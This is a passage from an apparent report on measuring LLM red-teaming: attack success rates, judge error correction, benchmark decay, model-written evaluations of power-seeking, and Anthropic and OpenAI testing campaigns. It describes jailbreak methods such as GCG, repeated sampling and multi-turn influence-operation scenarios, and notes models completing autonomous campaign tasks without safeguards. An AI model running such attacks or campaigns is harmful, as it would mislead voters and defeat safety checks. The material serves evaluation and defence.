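GPT-Red's success rate of under 4% measures how often an active attacker can still succeed. One attempt can involve a lot of work, because GPT-Red can query the target before it submits an attack. The rate also depends on the attacker's skill. If a stronger successor to GPT-Red succeeded in 10% of attempts against an unchanged GPT-5.6, the increase would be due to the better attacker. To compare models over time, OpenAI would have to keep a copy of the same attacker, which would gradually become outdated like a fixed benchmark.

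If OpenAI had run only the replay, it would have had a perfect score and no sign that new attacks still worked in the same scenarios. The replay was still useful because GPT-Red might never try the old human attacks, so OpenAI could not rely on it alone to find out whether they still worked.

### Turning findings into test sets

To replay a failure, a developer usually has to save more than the attacker's message. For the leak in which the chatbot confirms customers' email addresses, the shop needs the whole conversation, the invented database records, the chatbot's settings and the rule for judging the reply. Otherwise, the chatbot might pass next month only because someone has deleted the invented customer's record.

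Publishing the attacks creates another difficulty. Dziemian and colleagues released the contest's environment so other researchers can try new attacks in the same scenarios. They also released 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. This choice limits the harm the published attacks can do, but the attacks are nearly useless for comparing the closed models because those models all resisted them.

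A saved failure tests one case, and the developer usually wants to know about similar ones. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Google researchers developed for generating a whole test set for a new product. Developers first choose the dimensions the tests should cover, such as harmful subjects, kinds of text and regions of the world. They can include weaknesses that earlier tests revealed. A language model lists examples for each dimension, and the developers remove irrelevant ones and decide how many tests they want of each kind. The model then writes prompts that combine the examples. Each prompt has labels recording its combination, which developers can count to find gaps in the set.

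Radharapu and colleagues demonstrated this on an imaginary writing assistant with users around the world, whose developers wanted to prevent help with dangerous or illegal activities. For each activity, they ran the generator twice, each time with three randomly chosen kinds of text and three regions. This produced 3,269 prompts. They then searched these and several older collections for keywords from the three lists:

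| Collection | Prompts | Activity keywords per 100 prompts | Text-type keywords per 100 prompts | Region keywords per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 3,269 | 38.4 | 14.8 | 41.0 |
| Adaptation of the 2022 Gopher method | 3,899 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Anthropic's crowdworker attacks | 38,961 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The comparison favours AART because the keywords came from the lists that its generator used, whereas the crowdworkers had been attacking a different product without any such lists. The two collections contain about the same total number of activity keywords, roughly 1,250 each, but AART's is one-twelfth the size, so developers have a smaller set to run. AART also covers regions better in total, with about 1,340 keywords against 620.

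The team read 120 of the prompts and judged 92.5% to be of good quality and useful for testing. But the set was uneven. Five regions accounted for more than half of all regional keywords, and 13 kinds of text appeared in only one prompt each. Developers can correct this by changing the lists and generating more prompts.

All these measurements concern the prompts' topics, and a set can cover every region and activity with requests that a well-trained model easily refuses. Radharapu and colleagues say that AART found problems that human testing sometimes missed, but the keyword counts are not evidence of this. The researchers also warn that the generator may overlook new kinds of attack, including prompt injection, and that rare cases still need human experts.

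### Questions written by models

Language models can also write tests of a model's general tendencies. In December 2022, Ethan Perez, who had led the Gopher experiments, and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. A typical item is a multiple-choice question about whether the model would accept more power. The answer is the model's stated choice, which may differ from what it does when it has the opportunity.

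The main attraction of using models to write evaluations was speed. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could generate evaluations in minutes, compared with days or months for people. It still relied on people to check the questions.

In 2024, later researchers audited the part of the collection on risks from advanced AI and found that this checking had missed many faults. That part contains about 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest. Some items had answer options but no question, and some appeared more than ten times. Some options contained hints about which one to pick. In the categories on seeking power and wealth, the auditors found reversed answer keys, which would make a scoring program count cautious answers as dangerous.

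The auditors also compared models' answers to the human-written and model-written questions in each category. If both sets measured the same tendency, the results should have been similar. They differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest difference was for Claude 3 Haiku, which appeared to seek power in 25% of its answers to human-written questions and 88% of its answers to model-written ones. If the answer key for the model-written questions was reversed and the auditors had not yet corrected it, the second figure should be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

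Differences in format may explain some of the remaining gaps. For example, all of the human-written questions ended with "Answer:", and none of the model-written ones did. When the auditors generated new questions with a more capable model and matched their topics to the human-written set, the difference fell to two or three percentage points. The early results therefore don't show that models can't write good test questions.

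The human-written questions were not a reliable standard either. A language model judge rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the original model-written questions, though such a judge may favour text written by other models. The 8.1 is also hard to reconcile with the faults the auditors found by reading.

One of the auditors' checks would be useful for any test of this kind. They instructed a model to answer each question first in the most dangerous way and then in the safest way. If the answer didn't change, they flagged the question as suspect, because models with very different tendencies might get the same result on it. The check fails when a model refuses to play the dangerous role, so people still have to review the flagged questions.

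### How stored attacks lose their value

Even a test set without errors becomes less useful over time. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives three reasons: developers fix the weaknesses its attacks exploited, the attacks become part of models' safety training, and attackers develop new methods that the set doesn't contain.

Training on a benchmark's items is often sensible. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and disguised each one in several ways to make between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They also used HarmBench, together with a set of harmless requests, to choose among the trained models. A high HarmBench score for the chosen model would therefore be poor evidence that it resists other attacks, so they reported attack success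 rates on two different collections and used two more to check for unnecessary refusals.

The shop can do the same on a smaller scale by training its chatbot on some of the attacks it has collected and holding back the rest. If the attacks' success rate falls in both groups, the chatbot has learned something that applies beyond the training examples. If it falls only for the training attacks, the chatbot has probably just learned to recognise those messages.

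If 50 of the attacks are rewordings of one trick, a random division will put some in each part, and the chatbot can pass the held-back test by recognising the trick. The shop should therefore hold back whole kinds of attack, as well as some of the tasks in which the attacks occur. This can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 resisted all the stored contest attacks, but its success rate was only just over 50% on the hardest of OpenAI's held-back tests.

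A held-back set also becomes less useful each time developers use it to choose between versions of a model. If the shop trains 20 versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck, and the version may handle those particular attacks better than others. The shop needs another set that it uses only for the final measurement. It can keep the old attacks as regression tests, but it will need new attacks from people or an attacker model to find out how the chatbot handles unfamiliar methods.

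### What a benchmark score supports

A benchmark score applies only to the model version, items and settings tested. To interpret a score on attacks, readers also need to know how the model behaves without them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops shared benchmarks for AI, therefore compares each system's baseline behaviour with its behaviour under attack. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies to 20% of disguised requests. When the same requests are undisguised, the first gives harmful replies to 1% of them and the second to 18%. The first is vulnerable to the attacks, while the second is unsafe even without them.

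*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* argues that benchmarks used for release or purchasing decisions must explain "why each attack and hazard is in or out" and what they leave uncovered. Its attacks are all single messages. A good score would be relevant to a shop choosing a chatbot to answer customers' questions, but it would not show whether the chatbot obeys instructions in product reviews or complies with harmful requests after a long conversation.

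Even benchmarks on similar subjects can rank models differently. In Meta's tests of AI agents, Muse Spark complied with 2.4% of harmful requests on a benchmark of cyber misuse, while Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 8.5%. On AgentHarm, which covers a wider range of harmful tasks, Muse Spark complied with 26.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 8.2%. A company choosing between the two models would do better to rely on the benchmark whose tasks resemble its own.

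## How far an attack success rate can be trusted

Companies quote attack success rates to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers quote them to show that a new attack works better than older ones. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such claims with a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. The difference favours the new drug only if doctors counted survival in the same way for both groups. If they counted survivors after two years in one group and after three years in the other, the comparison would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

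Attack success rates are often hard to compare because testers may allow different query budgets, count different units, use different judges or choose different goals.

### Query budget and unit of count

If each independent try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Two testers could therefore truthfully report success rates of 2% and 64% for the same attack on the same target.

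Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a numerical search that adds a string of characters to each request. But the researchers who ran the comparison had sampled 392 replies to each request for Generation Exploitation and used a classifier to pick the most harmful-looking one, while they had judged only one reply per request for GCG. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

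Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition works without any attack by sending 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes a model's replies more random. The judge recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attacks also allowed about 50 tries. Its best attack reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but many elaborate attacks may work no better than repeating an undisguised request.

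The average success rate per try also doesn't determine how many goals an attacker will achieve. Suppose testers try 100 goals on two chatbots, and 2% of tries succeed on each. On the first chatbot, every goal has a 2% chance of success per try. On the second, tries at two of the goals always succeed and tries at the other 98 always fail. After 50 tries at each goal, the attacker would achieve about 64 goals on the first chatbot and two on the second.

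Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own tests. Raising the temperature left the success rate per reply at about 20%, except at the highest settings, but increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one. Readers can't convert one unit into the other without separate results for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often don't define the unit clearly. The contest figures of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people have the same problem.

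### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. Suppose an attacker model collects 500,000 replies from the shop's chatbot, of which 1% are real failures. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so it flags 3% of the harmless replies.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
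|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless replies | 14,850 | 480,150 | 495,000 |
| Total | 19,350 | 480,650 | 500,000 |

This judge classifies 97% of the replies correctly, but the measured attack success rate is 3.87%, almost four times the true rate. Only 23% of the flagged replies are real failures. Because harmless replies are far more common than real failures, a small error rate on them produces more flags than the real failures do.

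In the 2022 experiments on the Gopher chatbot, the classifier flagged 18,444 of 500,000 replies, or 3.7%. With the error rates assumed here, the true rate would be about 0.8%. The real classifier may have been much more accurate, but a reader needs to know its error rates to interpret the 3.7%.

If testers know these error rates, they can correct the measured rate *q*. It is the sum of real failures that the judge caught and harmless replies that it flagged:

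*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity),

where *p* is the true rate. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the shop, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 1%, which is the true rate.

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when failures are rare and too low when they are common. With the shop's judge, the uncorrected rate switches from too high to too low at a true rate of 23%. A true rate of 50% would appear as 46.5%.

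The correction needs a set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled, and at low rates this set has to be large. If the shop estimated its judge's specificity from 1,000 harmless replies, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would be zero to about 2.2%. With 10,000 replies, it would be about 0.6% to 1.4%. It would take less work for people to check a random 1,000 of the 19,350 flagged replies. That would show that the judge had caught real failures in about 0.9% of all replies, give or take 0.1 percentage points, but not how many it had missed.

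False alarms inflate the attack success rate much more when the shop sends many messages for each goal. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, and the shop sends 50 messages per goal and counts a goal as achieved when any reply is flagged, a chatbot that never fails will still have an attack success rate of 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, assuming the false alarms are independent.

The judge's errors can also differ between targets, so two equally safe systems can get different measured rates even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. On one system, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, so the measured rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate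 is 60%.

Correcting both rates with the same error estimates doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked exam answers as right or wrong. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure of the judge's quality that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the shared estimates. In the worse of Fiedler's two case studies, a comparison with shared estimates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Testers therefore need human labels for each target they compare, which removes much of the saving from an automatic judge.

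### Judges compared with human labels

Published tests of safety judges differ widely on how accurate the judges are, partly because researchers test them on different replies. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compares its judge's verdicts with people's on 500 replies. They agreed on 90.8%. The judge missed three of the 186 replies that people considered unsafe and flagged 43 of the 314 that they considered safe, so it measured the share of unsafe replies as 45% instead of 37%. That error is tolerable when more than a third of the replies are unsafe. If only 1% were, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 15% of replies, and about 93% of those flags would be false.

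*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian research institute, describes a much harder test. The team attacked four open models with five methods and used an automatic judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out the apparently harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to the harmful group, but its counts give 22%.)

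The researchers next tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one of them, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so a different cutoff could not have helped much.

The team labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The results therefore don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The test is still relevant to attack success rates, because the replies that look harmful determine the count. In the team's example on one model, an attack that samples many slightly altered requests had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

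Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges misjudged, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. A majority vote, such as the one in AutoRISE, can correct independent errors but not shared ones.

Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five gave their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on an existing definition or used an existing model to judge harmfulness.

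To measure the effect of these choices, Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators from the papers on the same replies. They tried two attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 requests in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 replies to the GCG attack without seeing the evaluators' results and counted 48 successes. The table shows five of the evaluators. The last column is calculated from the counts of misses and false alarms.

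| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Share of flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 22% |
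| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 83% |

From the HarmBench classifier alone, a researcher could conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model, and from OpenAI Moderation alone, that it was the less safe one, but the human labels show little difference between the models. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed many harmful Llama 3 replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation scores a reply without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

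The choice of judge matters less when one attack is much stronger than another. All eight evaluators ranked an attack that removes a model's tendency to refuse above GCG, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points. Small differences between attacks are less reliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models.

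The human labels have limits too. Wan and colleagues used one annotator, who could check whether computer code looked workable but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. They also required a fake news story to be plausible enough to cause harm, so an obvious joke counted as a failed attack. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Neither rule is wrong, but the same judge could have different error rates under each.

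### The choice of goals

The shop can change its attack success rate just by changing the mix of goals, even if the attacker, the chatbot and the judge stay the same. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of goals about one customer's address and 40% of goals about lists of buyers. A test with equal numbers of both has a success rate of 25%. If 90% of the goals are about addresses, the rate is 13%.

Some goals don't represent the harm being tested at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the study of 17 attacks, all of which were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The study had reported success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4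 in this category, but a model should answer the acceptable requests.

Testers also set goals through the instructions they give an attacker. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much these instructions matter. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found instructions ranging from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others didn't define it.

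Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five human exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each to name one of three harms (to people's autonomy, physical safety or psychological wellbeing) at one of three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version against five open models, and one judge scored the replies. After excluding failed runs, the team had 20,812 results.

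| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples of attacks or harms | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Naming a specific harm instead of a broad one raised the attack success rate from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm but lowered it for the other two types of harm. On the most heavily guarded open model, naming a severe physical harm seemed to trigger refusals that broader wording avoided.

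The evidence that examples and definitions have an effect is weaker than it looks in the table. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the type and detail of harm, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from. Some other feature of those originals could explain the difference.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the type of harm multiplies the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these changes would raise it to about 20% and 21% respectively. The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target, but neither mattered greatly, and the statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in the results. The choice of target might have mattered more with a wider range of models, since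 the team found lower success rates when it tested a proprietary frontier model.

Instructions also have a more serious effect, which these rates don't show. If the instructions never mention a kind of harm, the attacker may not look for it, and the report will then contain no failures of that kind. Feffer and colleagues conclude that such an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions left out.

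### Severity

An attack success rate counts every success equally. Suppose 5% of attacks on one version of the shop's chatbot reveal whether an email address belongs to an account, while 1% of attacks on another version reveal a full list of customers' addresses. The second version has the lower rate, but most customers would rather use the first.

Testers often discard information about severity when they turn a score into a yes or no. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, one judge rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only the maximum score counted, as in some published studies.

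Testers can report a separate rate for each level of severity, because an average score could treat many minor failures as equal to one disastrous one. They still have to decide what the levels mean, which depends on the request as well as the reply. Wan and colleagues counted steps towards a weapon or a hacking attack as a success even if the steps weren't fully functional, because the possible harm was so serious. For lower-severity requests, such as insults or defamation, they required the text itself to be capable of causing harm. Other testers could reasonably choose different thresholds, but readers need to know which ones they used.

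Severe failures are often also rare, which makes their rates the hardest to measure.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the shop's attacker model runs 500,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^500,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 6 in a million, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. When no failures are found, this 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

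The judge affects this limit too. One that flags 3% of harmless replies would raise about 15,000 false alarms in 500,000 tests, so a clean result usually requires a judge that very rarely flags harmless replies, such as a program that searches for the invented addresses, or people who review every flag. If the judge catches only half of the real failures, the limit doubles to 12 in a million. If it can't detect a certain kind of leak, the clean result provides no evidence about that kind.

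The tests must also be independent, which half a million rewordings of a few tricks would not be. Even with varied and independent tests, the limit applies only to messages like those the attacker model writes. Suppose one customer message in 1,000 mixes two languages, the attacker model never writes such messages, and the chatbot leaks data in reply to half of them. The chatbot would then leak data 500 times per million customer messages, more than 80 times the limit.

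The limit of 6 in a million applies to the average success rate of the attacker model's messages. One message could still work every time, as long as the model writes it less often than 6 times in a million. A determined adversary could find this message, or read about it online, and use it immediately.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that testing for misuse can support a claim of safety only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. As an example of how far testers can fall short, they cite an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

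Kaur calculates how much evidence a failed attack provides when the attacker breaks unsafe targets more often than safe ones. If an attack campaign would break an unsafe target 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign reduces the odds that the target is unsafe to one-ninth of what they were. If an unsafe model gives an unsafe response to one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to one in 2,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe responses. But if the campaign breaks safe targets 85% of the time, one failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. These rates are hypothetical, and testers would need targets already known to be safe or unsafe to measure them.

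Researchers have also tried to estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one safe reply doesn't mean the next will be safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some requests led to a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply on each try, 50 tries would produce one only about 0.5% of the time.

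Jones and colleagues therefore estimated each question's probability of failure instead of recording only whether it failed. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 questions, they took the ten with the highest failure probabilities, *p*, and converted each to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, predicts that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The team extended this line to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

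The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. This is useful when the alternative is a clean test result with no warning. However, the method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt, so it can extend test results to a larger number of similar messages but can't predict failures on messages that users or adversaries write differently.

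### Attackers and judges from one model family

Developers often build the attacker and judge from the same model family, so the two have similar training data and may have similar gaps. For example, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a Qwen3 model as the attacker and used a larger Qwen3 model to write its example goals, disguises and judging criteria. During training, the judge was either Qwen3-8B or the target itself. The larger Qwen3 model also judged the final test on familiar goals.

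The trained attacker succeeded much less often on new goals, where Garak's separate detectors judged the replies. Because the judge had changed too, the unfamiliar goals may not explain the whole drop. Even the untrained attacker's success rate was 13 percentage points lower on the new set.

If the attacker and the judge share a weakness, the attacker may rarely provoke a failure and the judge may miss it when it occurs. Suppose a family of models handles insults in a certain dialect poorly, and the chatbot replies offensively to 10% of messages in that dialect. The attacker writes only 500 of its 500,000 messages in it, which produces 50 failures. The judge flags 10 of them, which are easy to overlook among more than 19,000 flags. A better judge might flag 45 of the 50, but it can't flag failures on messages the attacker never wrote.

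Training can add another bias, because an attacker learns whatever its judge rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with a general safety classifier might learn only to provoke profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. The attacker may also learn to draw out replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they improved their messages step by step, and found that people didn't consistently rate the later replies as more harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite evidence that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Whether this raises or lowers an attack success rate probably depends on the judging criteria.

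Defenders of model-based red-teaming can reply that a biased search still finds real failures. The shop can repair a confirmed leak without knowing how common it is, even if the attacker tried only one kind of trick. Kaur adds that a reproduced failure proves the target can produce the harm, and no number of clean results can rule that out. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise do not apply their criticism of success rates to red-teaming that looks for examples of failure.

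This is a good defence of the search, but only for failures that someone has confirmed. In the shop's run of 500,000 tests, about three in four flags were false. At a minute each, checking all 19,350 flags would take one person about eight working weeks. The shop could instead group similar replies, as Perez and colleagues did, and have people check a few from each group. That would give it a list of real faults to repair, but the number of flags in each group would still depend on what the attacker tends to write and what the judge can recognise.

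## Case reports of the three methods combined

Developers usually combine human testers, attacker models and benchmarks when they prepare a model for release. People find and check failures, a language model generates more tests, and a fixed set of tests shows whether a repair worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have described this work on their own models in enough detail to follow some failures from discovery to repair.

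### An election test that began with experts

In June 2024, Anthropic described its loop for turning human findings into repeatable tests. Experts write down a threat model, probe by hand and standardise the inputs that work, and a language model then writes variations of those inputs. Anthropic had used this loop for national security risks and for elections.

Anthropic published the most detail about elections. *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how its testers looked for wrong or outdated answers to voters' honest questions, and for help given to people who wanted to mislead voters. Outside specialists began with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, then moved on to adversarial ones. They tried each question several times, recorded the replies and wrote down the correct answers. They found that an earlier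 version of Claude sometimes gave outdated information about registration and voting requirements. Anthropic and the specialists agreed on about ten remedies. Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of this expert testing in 2024.

Anthropic gave a language model a handful of the specialists' questions as examples and had it write hundreds more, because the specialists didn't have time to write that many themselves. One set contained over 700 questions about election administration in the European Union. Reviewers read a random 64 of them and judged 89% to be generally relevant. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 79% to 95%, so roughly 40 to 150 of the 700 questions may have been irrelevant.

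Anthropic addressed this noise by using a large set of questions. A larger set reduces the effect of chance on a score, but a generator that writes 11% irrelevant questions will probably do so in a set of 7,000 as well. These questions only slightly distort a comparison between two versions of a model. If they never show any change, an improvement of 50 percentage points on the relevant questions would appear as about 45 points on the whole set.

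Anthropic then used the set to check two of the remedies. The first was adding Claude's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, to the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic compared Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus without these instructions and Claude 3 Opus with them, and reported a 47.2% improvement in how often the model mentioned the date when it should. The second was training Claude 3 Opus to refer people to authoritative sources. It did this 10.4% more often than Claude 2, which had not had that training.

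The evidence for the instructions is potentially much better than the evidence for the training, because Anthropic ran the same model with and without the instructions. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus differ in far more than one piece of training, so the 10.4% can't all be credited to that training. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 47.2% is a difference in percentage points or a relative gain, or which two of the three models it compares.

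### The same test two years later

By April 2026, Claude could search the web, which gave Anthropic a different remedy for outdated answers. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections, each in three wordings, and checked whether the model searched before answering. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a model can search and still give the wrong polling date.

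To test for misuse, Anthropic used 300 harmful requests paired with 300 legitimate ones, based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one. The set is therefore saturated for these models but still useful as a regression test.

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 would have looked nearly perfect if tested only on the 600 single messages, but they did less well in simulated conversations. Anthropic modelled these conversations on influence operations, in which organised groups use fake people and fabricated content to sway opinion. Over several turns, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

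Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run such a campaign by itself. With their safeguards and training in place, the latest models refused almost every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction in practice. Someone had to decide that autonomous campaigns were a threat worth measuring before this test could be designed, since generating variations on a question about voter registration would not have led to it.

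### OpenAI's outside testers and o1

OpenAI tested its o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, in similar stages in 2024. It recruited outside testers to examine the models' resistance to jailbreaks, their replies to people planning real-world attacks, their uses in the natural sciences, and broader topics such as their ability to do AI research. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company organises such campaigns.

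Staff choose the initial subjects because they know the early test results and what the model is likely to do better than the last one. They recruit testers with relevant expertise, who can then add subjects. For o1, scientists assessed how well the models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how they handled questions of laboratory safety. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias.

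OpenAI also has to decide which version the testers receive. Testers given an early version without safety measures can learn what the model is capable of, but not whether the planned measures will work, and some of their findings may be obsolete by release. Testers of the released product can examine every safeguard, including account monitoring, but by then the public is using it too.

The choice of interface affects what testers look for. They can send many prompts automatically through an API, while an ordinary chat window leads them to behave more like customers. OpenAI has also built a page that displays several replies side by side. Testers record each prompt and reply with the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for the rating, so that staff can reuse the example later.

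Before OpenAI can turn an example into a test, it must decide what the model should have done. Sometimes an existing policy covers the case, and sometimes the company has to write one. Ahmad and colleagues describe a case from GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. Testers noticed that it occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built an automatic check to detect when it used any other. As with the shop's email leak, a program could look for the problem once a person had recognised it.

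Human testers found gaps in how DALL-E 3 handled sexual content, self-harm and images likely to spread misinformation. OpenAI then used the testers' prompts as seeds for GPT-4 to write many more. In DALL-E 3, a language model passes the user's request to the image generator. A classifier built on GPT-4 checked whether that language model had refused or sufficiently rewritten each bad request.

OpenAI says it followed this approach for o1, but the worked examples of conversion come from its other models. Neither the announcement nor the paper by Ahmad and colleagues gives the number of o1's testers, the failures they found, or the share of its later tests that began with a human finding. It is therefore hard to judge how much each part of the o1 campaign contributed, although the campaign is good evidence of how OpenAI divided the work.

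### Government testers and OpenAI's products

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), experts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities that year in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI reports that it fixed them within one business day.

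The outside experts found faults that OpenAI's internal testing had not. But the company does not say whether its automated tests covered that part of the product and missed the faults, or did not cover it at all. CAISI's team also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. The case is therefore stronger evidence for bringing in specialists with a different background, here conventional computer security, than for using people over models.

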